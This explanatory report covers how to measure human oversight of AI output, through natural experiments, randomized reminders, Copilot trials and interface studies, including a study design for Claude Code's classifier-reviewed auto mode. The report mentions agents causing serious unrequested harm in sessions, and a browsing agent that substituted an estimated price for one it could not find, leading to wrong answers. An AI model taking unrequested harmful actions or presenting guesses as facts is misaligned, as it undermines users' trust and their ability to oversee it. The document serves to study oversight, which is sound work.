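Staff also caught many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When social workers followed up, they accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. This is stronger evidence that staff made good decisions, because it doesn't rely on the recalculated score being correct.

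Staff may not have realized that any score was wrong. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information, so they could reach a sound decision without noticing the error. But they weren't simply ignoring the tool. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for reports that the correct score would have flagged rose from 58% to 71%.

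The fault affected particular kinds of records rather than a random set, so families with wrong scores may have differed from other families in ways that staff could see. The study therefore can't measure exactly how much a wrong score changed decisions. But among reports that deserved a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, which suggests that the errors did little damage in those cases.

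De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that newer staff might rely on it more. The result also may not apply to someone who asks an agent for a program but can't read the code, because that person has less independent information. The natural experiment's main advantage over a planted-error test is that the decisions were real. Deliberately giving staff wrong scores about children at risk would have been unethical.

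An AI company could study its own faults in a similar way. If a chatbot drew on outdated documents for three days, the company could rerun the affected questions with the right documents, find the answers that had been wrong, and count how many users corrected them. The company would need to have kept the original answers and everything the model received. The count would still leave out corrections made outside the chat.

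### The August 2026 change of default in Claude Code

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode (classifier review) the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API, whose default Anthropic planned to change the following month. Users who had pinned a different default kept it.

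This staggered change could produce better evidence than comparing people who chose different modes. Anthropic reported that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but those users had opted in and may already have been more productive.

A study could compare Team and Enterprise sessions in the weeks before and after August 14. Both plans serve organizations, so they are more alike than Enterprise and Pro. The effect of the new default would be the change among Team customers minus the change among Enterprise customers. If Enterprise later adopted the new default, the researchers could check whether the same effect appeared there.

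Choosing an outcome to measure is difficult because auto mode removes most permission prompts, and approvals of those prompts would be the obvious measure of oversight. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so many of the remaining prompts would come from unusually troublesome sessions. Users might reject more of them without having become any more careful. Interruptions aren't directly comparable between modes either, because users in auto mode have to interrupt actions that they could otherwise have rejected at a prompt.

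A better outcome to measure would be the rate of serious unrequested harm in a random sample of all sessions, graded the same way on both plans. Serious harm is probably rare, so the sample would have to be very large. Suppose it occurs in 10 of every 10,000 sessions on both plans, and the new default reduces that to 8 on the Team plan. The researchers would need about 750,000 graded sessions from each plan in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

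The analysis should also include every Team session, even those that stayed in manual mode. People who pinned manual approval may do riskier work, so leaving them out would bring back self-selection. Including them dilutes the measured effect, as virtual private networks did in Italy. If only 40% of Team sessions moved from manual approval to auto mode, a fall of two harmful sessions per 10,000 overall would mean a fall of five per 10,000 among those that moved.

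Several other things could distort the comparison. Anthropic announced the change on August 7, so some people probably switched early, and the researchers should leave out the week between the announcement and the change. On the same day, the company stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier, which could have led them to use auto mode more even without a new default. Enterprise customers may also have stricter rules and different kinds of projects. Those differences cancel out only if harm on the two plans would otherwise have changed in parallel, which the researchers could partly test with data from earlier months.

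The planned switch for Enterprise also left only a short period for comparison. A few weeks of data might show whether auto mode prevents accidents at first, but not whether people gradually stop watching the agent. The result also wouldn't show how well people oversee agents in general, because the change both replaced human approval with a classifier and altered how users worked. Anthropic could have made the customer groups comparable by randomly choosing which accounts received the new default first.

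## How can a product change be designed to measure cause and effect?

A company can build random assignment into almost any change to its product, including one meant to make people check more.

A chatbot's log of clicks on its links to sources can't show whether clicking prevents mistakes, because careful people may click more. If the chatbot also shows a reminder to check to some users, chosen at random, the reminder can serve as what statisticians call an instrument (or instrumental variable). This is something that pushes people towards a behavior at random and affects the outcome in no other way. Engineers use the word differently. To them, instrumenting a feature means adding code that records how people use it, such as the code that logs the clicks.

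### A random reminder

In an encouragement design, researchers encourage a randomly chosen group to check and leave everyone free to do so or not. They can't force people to check carefully, because even when a product requires a click, people can click without reading.

Suppose a company shows half its users a reminder to check the AI's answer before using it. Each user completes one piece of work, and experts check that work for errors without knowing who saw the reminder.

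| | No reminder | Reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who check | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Finished work with an error | 8.0% | 7.4% | −0.6 points |

The fall of 0.6 points is the effect of showing the reminder, which is all the company needs to know if it is only deciding whether to keep it. The effect of checking is larger, because the reminder changed what only six in every 100 users did. If it reduced errors only by getting those six to check, then:

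effect of checking = change in errors / change in share who check = −0.6 points / 0.06 = −10 points

The next table shows one way that 10,000 users could produce these figures.

| Users | Number | Errors without reminder | Errors with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check either way | 1,000 | 44 | 44 |
| Check only if reminded | 600 | 84 | 24 |
| Don't check either way | 8,400 | 672 | 672 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 740 |

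The reminder prevents 60 errors, all among the 600 people who check because of it. Their error rate falls from 14% to 4%. Within the group that got no reminder, a simple comparison would show error rates of 4.4% for people who check and 8.4% for people who don't. That four-point gap mixes the effect of checking with differences between the two sets of people.

Researchers would see only the totals, since they can't tell which reminded users would have checked anyway. They call the 600 who checked only because of the reminder "compliers". Spotify's guide *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* points out that compliers are not a fixed group, because someone who responds to one prompt may ignore another. The 10-point effect might therefore be different for the 84% who ignored this reminder, or if an employer made everyone check.

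### How the estimate can go wrong

Users have to be assigned at random to see the reminder or not, and the groups have to stay comparable afterwards. If the reminder annoys hasty users so much that they abandon their work, the experts will grade only what the more patient users in that group finished. The reminder will then seem to reduce errors even if it has no effect on anyone's accuracy.

Any effect the reminder has on errors must come from getting people to check. But the reminder might also lead users to write more detailed requests, which could improve the AI's answers. According to Spotify, this condition is often the hardest to defend.

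The invented figures above show a warning sign of this problem. For checking to account for the whole fall of 60 errors, the 600 compliers must have made errors at least 10% of the time without it, compared with 8% for users overall. That is possible if the reminder mainly affects people with difficult work. But if the compliers made errors at only the average rate, checking could have prevented at most 48 of the 60 errors, and the rest of the fall would need another explanation.

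A medical trial seems to have had this problem. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalyzed an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received reminders about patients who were due a flu shot. Among 2,893 patients in 1980, the reminders raised vaccination from 19.0% to 30.7%, while hospitalizations for respiratory problems fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. Dividing the 1.4-point fall in hospitalizations by the 11.7-point rise in vaccination (1.4 / 0.117) would attribute a reduction of about 12 points to the vaccine.

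However, when the researchers allowed for the reminders to affect health in ways other than through vaccination, patients who would have had the shot anyway seemed to benefit about as much as those who had it because of the reminders. Extra vaccinations can't explain the first group's benefit. The researchers suggest that doctors may also have given other treatment, advised patients on avoiding infection, or vaccinated them earlier. The estimates were very imprecise, and even the overall fall in hospitalizations could have been due to chance. The vaccine may still have worked, but the trial is weak evidence that it did.

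An AI company could test whether a reminder to check the AI's work affects errors in other ways by studying users whose employers already require them to check everything. If the reminder reduced their errors too, it would be doing more than getting people to check.

**The reminder must not put anyone off checking.** Some users might find it irritating and skip a check they would otherwise have made. Suppose it prompts 8% of users to check and puts off 2%, so checking rises by six percentage points. If checking lowers the risk of error by eight points for the first group and two points for the second, the overall error rate falls by 0.6 points. Dividing that by the rise in checking (0.06) gives an estimated effect of 10 points, which is too high for both groups.

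Errors in counting checks also distort the result. If the reminder raised checking by 10 points but four of those points were off-platform, the logs would record a rise of only six points, and the estimated effect of checking would be 10 points when the true effect was six. If the true rise in checking were six points, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure it as 4.5 points, which would increase the estimated effect from 10 points to 13.3.

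A reminder that hardly changes how often people check also gives an unreliable estimate, because the calculation divides by that change, which is close to zero. Spotify notes that a more forceful prompt can fix this but is more likely to affect the outcome in other ways. For example, hiding the answer for 30 seconds might get more people to check, but it might also give them time to rethink the whole task.

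### How many users does the test need?

A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is:

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average error rate and *d* is the difference that researchers want to detect. The 16 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, *p* is 0.077, halfway between 8.0% and 7.4%, and *d* is 0.006:

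16 × 0.077 × 0.923 / 0.006² ≈ 32,000 users per group

A trial needs only about 500 users per group to detect a rise in checking from 10% to 16%. A trial that small can show that a reminder makes people check, but may reveal almost nothing about whether the checks catch errors.

Even the large trial would leave much uncertainty. With 32,000 users per group, the margin of error on the 0.6-point fall would be about 0.4 points either way. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who study politics and governance, suggests dividing both the estimate and its uncertainty by the share of compliers. The effect of checking could be from about three to 17 points.

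The required sample shrinks quickly if more people respond to the reminder. If it led 12% of users to check, instead of 6%, and checking helped them just as much, about 7,600 users per group would be enough.

Planted errors would further reduce the number of users needed, because every user would have an error to find. Suppose 60% of users miss a planted error without the reminder and 55.5% miss it with the reminder, the same proportional fall as from 8.0% to 7.4%. Researchers would then need only about 1,900 users per group, but they would still have to judge whether the planted errors resembled the AI's real ones.

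### The Copilot experiments

Between 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as developers typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) used these experiments to estimate Copilot's effect on output in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They didn't measure whether developers checked the suggestions, but the experiments show how hard it is to estimate an effect precisely when many people who are offered a tool don't use it.

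Microsoft emailed its chosen developers about Copilot, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two more emails in February 2023 raised the sign-up rate to 42.5% within two weeks. Accenture also offered training and asked managers to encourage their staff, and uptake leveled off at around 60% after a month or two. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order within about six weeks.

Cui and colleagues used random access to Copilot as an instrument for using it, because comparing developers who used Copilot with those who didn't would have reintroduced self-selection. They also gave more weight to periods when uptake differed most between the randomized groups. The table shows the estimated increase in completed pull requests among developers who used Copilot because they had access.

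| Company | Developers | Estimated increase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% |

Data from nearly 5,000 developers suggested that Copilot increased output, but could not show whether the increase was small or very large. Output varied greatly between developers, and many completed no pull requests in a typical week. Without the extra weighting, the combined estimate was a 19% increase, with an interval from −11% to 48%.

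Merely offering access had a smaller effect. Cui and colleagues estimate that at Microsoft and Accenture, before the comparison groups could join, the offer raised completed pull requests by 4.7%, with an interval from about −2% to 12%.

The way a company encourages people can also change who responds. Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers may have adopted Copilot to satisfy their managers, whereas Microsoft's emails left developers freer to sign up because they expected to benefit. Prompts to check an AI's work could differ in the same way. A manager's instruction might produce many hurried checks, while an optional reminder might mostly lead people who already had doubts to check.

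At Accenture, Copilot raised the number of builds by an estimated 92%, while the share that succeeded fell by 17%. A build turns code into a working program and is a basic check of whether the code works. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted more suggestions and used builds to find the mistakes. If we counted only builds, this would look like greater care.

Business decisions also disrupted the experiments. Microsoft gave its comparison group access earlier than planned, after developers asked for it. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial when layoffs removed 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative but very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined result from 26% to 21%. The companies ran the experiments for their own purposes, and nobody registered the analysis in advance. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

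### Anthropic's prompt to check

In September 2026 Anthropic released a "discernment-nudge" skill, a set of instructions that leads Claude to encourage checking. The company says it tested the skill with "a few enterprises" and that "directional evidence" suggests pauses increase discernment, its term for judging whether AI output is accurate and relevant. It gives no figures and doesn't describe a comparison group. It plans to study the skill's effect on organizations further.

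Public Agent Wiki's *discernment-nudge skill (anthropics/skills)* contains a copy of the instructions. After an answer the user may act on, Claude adds two or three questions the user could send back. Each refers to something specific in the answer, such as a figure or an assumption. One example is whether a rule about security deposits depends on the user's state, which a tenant might overlook. Claude offers the questions at most once per conversation. It doesn't offer them in casual chats, for code the user will run, or when the user has already asked it to double-check or cite sources.

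These rules make it misleading to compare conversations with and without the nudge. Claude withholds the questions from some users who are already checking, which could make the nudge seem to reduce checking. It also withholds them in casual chats, where people have little reason to check, which could make the nudge seem to increase checking.

In a proper test, Claude would decide whether an answer qualifies and write both the answer and the questions before the software randomly shows or hides the questions. Claude's current instructions are to use the skill before finalizing its reply, so switching the skill on for only some users could also change the answers Claude gives them.

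The log should record whether users sent a suggested question or wrote their own. Someone can send a suggested question without thinking about it, and a classifier might still count it as questioning Claude's reasoning. Claude also answers the question, so any improvement could come from Claude reviewing its own work. To find out whether the person adds anything, researchers could include a third group for whom Claude works through the same questions by itself before replying.

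Pausing might also reduce errors, whatever the questions are about. EGAP describes a voting experiment in which some people received an automated call about recycling instead of one about voting. Similarly, another group of Claude users could see questions about layout, such as whether to put the answer in a table. If they also made fewer errors, the content of the checking questions would probably not fully explain the improvement.

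The main outcome should be errors in the finished work, judged by someone who doesn't know which version the user saw. Researchers should also survey a random sample from each group about any checking they did outside the platform. The experiment should run long enough to show whether people start to ignore the questions. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, so results from the first few days could be too optimistic.

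### Assigning users or teams

A company could randomly assign each user to a version with the nudge or one without it, and keep them on that version throughout the test. If it randomized by conversation instead, a tenant who learned from the nudge to ask about local rules on Monday might ask again on Tuesday without it, making Tuesday's conversation a poor example of behavior without the nudge. When users are assigned to versions, the number of users matters more than the number of conversations, because conversations by the same person tend to be alike.

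Colleagues can also influence each other. *Experimental Design for Product Launches with Collaborative User Networks* (Kala and Wong, 2026) describes how Airbnb tests new features on hosts who manage properties together. The company randomly chooses whole networks of hosts to receive prompts to try a feature, while everyone else can still turn it on themselves. Kala and Wong estimate that assigning hosts individually would underestimate the effect by about 25%, because prompted and unprompted hosts would influence each other.

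Assigning whole teams usually requires more people, because teammates' results tend to be similar. If teams are about the same size, the required sample grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × correlation between teammates' results

For teams of six with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, the top of the range that Kala and Wong found at Airbnb. In the reminder example, assigning teams would raise the number of users needed per group from 32,000 to 48,000. But if assigning individuals hid a quarter of the effect, researchers would be looking for a difference of 0.45 points instead of 0.6, and would need about 57,000 per group. Assigning teams could therefore require fewer people.

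A few very large teams can make the groups unbalanced. Airbnb divides its largest networks into smaller clusters of hosts who work closely together, and accepts a little contact between clusters. An AI company could likewise divide a very large customer into departments.

### Staged and alternating rollouts

If everyone will eventually receive a feature, a company can randomize the order in which users get it. Suppose it introduces a reminder to a new random group of users every two weeks. Eight weeks after the first group starts, some users will have had the reminder for eight weeks and others for two, but all of them will have the same AI models. Differences between the groups will show how people's responses change with exposure to the reminder. Because chance decides when each person starts, this comparison separates the effect of experience from the effects of joining date and calendar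 time, which is difficult with ordinary logs.

The comparison with people who have never seen the reminder ends when the last group receives it. At the manufacturer in the Copilot study, that took only about six weeks. A company that wants to know whether people still respond to the reminder after six months would have to withhold it from a small random group for that long.

Sometimes a company can't divide people into groups, for example because they share the same code reviewers. It could instead turn the feature on for everyone in some weeks and off in others, choosing the weeks at random. Researchers call this a switchback design. Random weeks are safer than strict alternation, which might match a regular cycle such as a deadline every second Friday.

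Switchbacks work poorly if people form habits that last after the change is turned off. If a reminder raises checking from 10% to 16%, but people still check 12% of the time in the weeks without it, the measured difference will be four percentage points instead of six. Researchers could ignore the first few days after each switch, but a lasting habit would still shrink the difference. Switchbacks also need many weeks of data, because everyone in the same week experiences the same deadlines, outages and model updates.

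### Measuring errors outside the log

The log can record who saw a reminder and some of the resulting checks, but the company usually needs other sources to tell whether the finished work was right. One source is later corrections, such as a landlord rejecting a tenant's letter because the notice period is wrong, or an accountant finding a mistake in an invoice.

Corrections by the users themselves are less reliable because a reminder may also help them notice old mistakes, which would raise the number of corrections even if new work contained fewer errors. Corrections by outsiders who don't know about the reminder avoid this problem, but outsiders miss errors too. If they found half the errors in each group, the difference in the reminder example would shrink from 0.6 points to 0.3, and the trial would need about 66,000 users per group. Expert graders would find more of the errors, but they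 would have to be paid.

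## What have randomized trials of interfaces found, and when do they mislead?

In an interface trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a screen or workflow, then count how often each group catches the AI's mistakes and how often it rejects correct output. If they set tasks whose answers they already know, they don't need to pay expert graders. Some designs have made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they can also make people reject more good advice. People may behave differently in a trial than at work.

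### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow an AI's mistaken advice less often if the interface gives them a reason to think before they see it. They called such designs "cognitive forcing functions". Online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and picked a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI advised them, and on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

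In some designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to either give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two randomly chosen designs. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to replace. The last row is derived from the other two.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
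|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong (a quarter of questions) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (three-quarters) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time when they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. People without AI did much better on the same questions, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

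Across all questions, forcing designs were no better than immediate advice, because people also seem to have made less use of good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes forcing functions as reducing reliance on correct predictions. Results didn't differ significantly between the forcing designs, even though waiting added 30 seconds to every question and clicking a button took only a moment.

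Participants' opinions of a design were a poor guide to how well it protected them from the AI's mistakes. People who trusted the AI more or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users could therefore pick a less protective one.

Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that they helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought. De Jong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 follow-up experiment with partial explanations, which leave people to work out some of the reasoning themselves. If people who volunteer for such studies enjoy thinking more than most users do, the trials will overstate the benefit.

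*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI either as a first opinion or as a second opinion, after giving their own answer. Physicians made better diagnoses with either arrangement than with conventional resources, so AI advice can help even when it comes first.

### Displaying an agent's steps

An agent's work is harder to judge than a single suggestion, because an error may be in any of dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how to display those steps, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its actions in text and screenshots.

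In the first study, participants used the agent with its normal display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

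The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent almost nine minutes per task with the checklist and six and a half with the others. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of these results. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

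In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this display with the ordinary record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with each. The counts in the table follow from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
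|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but people caught no more errors. The whole gain came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, and they were more confident when they missed one.

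The checklist's green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. A check mark appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. However, the study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a real improvement in catching errors. Participants could also use a web browser, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

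### The effort of checking code

An interface can also change how tiring the work is. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete three Python programming tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions in the code, a chat window or structured prompts. With AI, people worked faster, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload.

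Stress and fatigue nevertheless increased over the tasks. To find out why, the researchers measured checking load by combining signs of effort, including failures, pauses, rewritten code, switching, and the time before someone first compiled the program. This measure accounted for part of the increase.

The experiment controlled which interface people used, but not how much checking they had to do. A programmer who found a task difficult would probably have more failures and pauses, and would also end up more tired. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about the interfaces than about whether checking causes fatigue.

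### Links to sources

Links to sources could make an AI's answer easier to check by giving people something to compare it with. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined sources and explanations separately. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people distinguish good answers from bad.

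Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. For example, a tenant might doubt a chatbot's answer if it gives the notice period as two months and later as three. Editing out such contradictions without correcting the answer would remove a useful warning.

An AI's sources can mislead people when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

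In some cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 such cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source did.

This doesn't show that the sources changed the physicians' minds. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, and a plausible wrong answer could both persuade them and make its sources seem more supportive. They also all saw the sources and had a second chance to think about each question. A trial that randomly showed or hid the sources would separate the sources' effect from the effects of a persuasive answer and a second look.

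### Explanations and warning lights for physicians

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. The first group had no AI. The second saw an AI's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

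The results for wrong diagnoses give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw the brief diagnosis. When they saw the list, they gave the AI's wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases.

The format also changed how accurate the advice was. The AI was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a brief diagnosis. In cases where its accuracy was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. But that analysis left out the cases where better advice could have made the most difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was correct. The trial supports having this AI write out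 its reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that reading the reasoning makes people better at catching mistakes.

Two other experiments found that explanations gave limited protection against misleading advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the AI's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

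A warning about a particular answer may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

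The result doesn't mean that the physicians checked more. The light gave them new information about which recommendations to doubt, so they could improve just by following it. The score also covers all six cases, so it combines errors caught with good advice rejected. The lights might work less well in ordinary use than they did for planted errors, because different AI models can make the same mistake, which could then get a green light.

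### Giving physicians wrong advice on purpose

Some trials vary the accuracy of the advice instead of the interface. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which were error-free for one randomly assigned group and contained serious errors in three of the six cases for the other.

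The physicians scored 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by an average of 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so a log that recorded only whether they consulted it would not have revealed the problem.

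The comparison group in this trial had good advice, so some of the gap reflects help that the other group didn't get. The trial therefore doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. Buçinca and colleagues could separate harm from lost help because they included people who worked alone.

Wrong advice can have an even larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

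Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they divide by a different number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 estimates from tissue images with AI support. Bad advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 cases, or 7%. The 560 include estimates for which the AI's advice was good, so a rate based only on wrong advice would be higher.

When AI errors occur naturally, harm can be rare as a share of all observations but much more common relative to the number of errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers judged that a pathologist had been harmed by adopting an AI error in 12. That is 0.2% of all observations, but equal to a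 tenth of the number in which the AI was wrong. A hospital needs the share of all observations to estimate total harm, and the comparison with AI errors to judge how well its pathologists resist bad advice.

### When errors are rarer than in the trial

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions in Buçinca and colleagues' study and in half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. Errors may be much less common in ordinary work, and people who seldom see one may stop looking, as happens in airport screening. The balance between catching errors and rejecting good output also changes with the error rate.

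In Buçinca and colleagues' data, forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five points when the AI was right. If those two effects stayed the same, the overall change would be:

change in accuracy = share of advice that is wrong × 19 points − share that is right × 5 points

With a quarter of the advice wrong, this calculation gives a one-point gain in accuracy, which matches the experiment. With 5% wrong, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points. The break-even error rate is about 21%. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded, and people might respond differently if errors were rarer.

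A forcing design could still be worthwhile at the lower error rate, but in this example preventing a wrong answer caused by bad advice would have to matter about five times as much as avoiding one when the advice was good. That might be true when the AI proposes a dangerous command, but probably not when it suggests a lunch. A trial should therefore report results for correct and incorrect output separately, so that readers can apply their own error rates and estimates of harm.

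Researchers could use the AI's real errors to get a realistic error rate, but then someone has to find them. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses. If those reports are the only count, it excludes any fabrications the cardiologists missed.

### When researchers ask people to look for errors

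In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, participants had to say whether each answer was correct. At work, people also have to decide whether to check at all:

share of errors caught = share of errors in output that people check × share they catch when they check

Suppose people check 40% of an agent's wrong answers and catch the error in 54% of those checks, so they catch about 22% of all errors. A new display raises the success rate of checks to 65%, but it also makes the agent look so reliable that people check only 30% of its wrong answers. They now catch less than 20% of all errors. In a trial where participants are told to check every answer, the display would look like an improvement, although it makes oversight worse in ordinary use.

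Participants doubted they would be as careful in everyday life. One noticed they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they wouldn't make the same effort for low-stakes tasks.

Observation can exaggerate the benefit of a display that makes errors easier to find, and it could also make a reminder to check look useless. If people already check everything because researchers are watching, a reminder can't make them check more. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing the study in general terms, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and explaining its exact purpose afterward.

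Low stakes may instead make participants less careful. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $2.50 each and gave the best performer in each batch a $3 bonus, a much weaker incentive than a patient's health or a working database. People at work may also be in more of a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger, which a trial that only counted mistakes would have missed.

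### When the interface is no longer new

Many of these trials were short. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies took an hour each. Fan and colleagues mostly tested people in a single session, with a small follow-up the next day. People may study a warning light carefully the first six times they see it, but stop noticing it after a few hundred. Similarly, Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

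But people can also get better with practice. Participants found Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display hard to learn, so an hour may have been too short to show its benefits. Opinions can change too. Vella and Blincoe found that six months later, engineers still thought AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work had gotten worse. A high rating at the end of one session is therefore weak evidence that people will want to keep using an interface.

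To measure lasting effects, researchers have to keep people in their original groups and plant errors at several points. Suppose that in the first week people catch 60% of planted errors with a warning light and 45% without it, and that after three months they catch 48% with it and 45% without it. The light's benefit has fallen from 15 percentage points to three. If researchers had followed only the people with the light, they couldn't have told whether the light had become less useful or the later errors were harder to find.

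### When participants affect each other

A trial can understate an effect when colleagues influence each other, as Kala and Wong estimated for Airbnb. Shared reviewers can lead a trial to exaggerate the effect.

Suppose a firm shows half its staff a reminder to ask a colleague to check the AI's work, and the colleagues have time for 100 checks a week. Before the reminder, each half of the staff gets 50 checks. Afterward, the reminded half gets 80 and the other half gets 20. Comparing the two halves suggests that the reminder quadrupled checking, but the total hasn't changed. Showing everyone the reminder wouldn't increase checking unless the firm also made more time for it.

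Assigning whole teams helps here too, as long as each team has its own reviewers.

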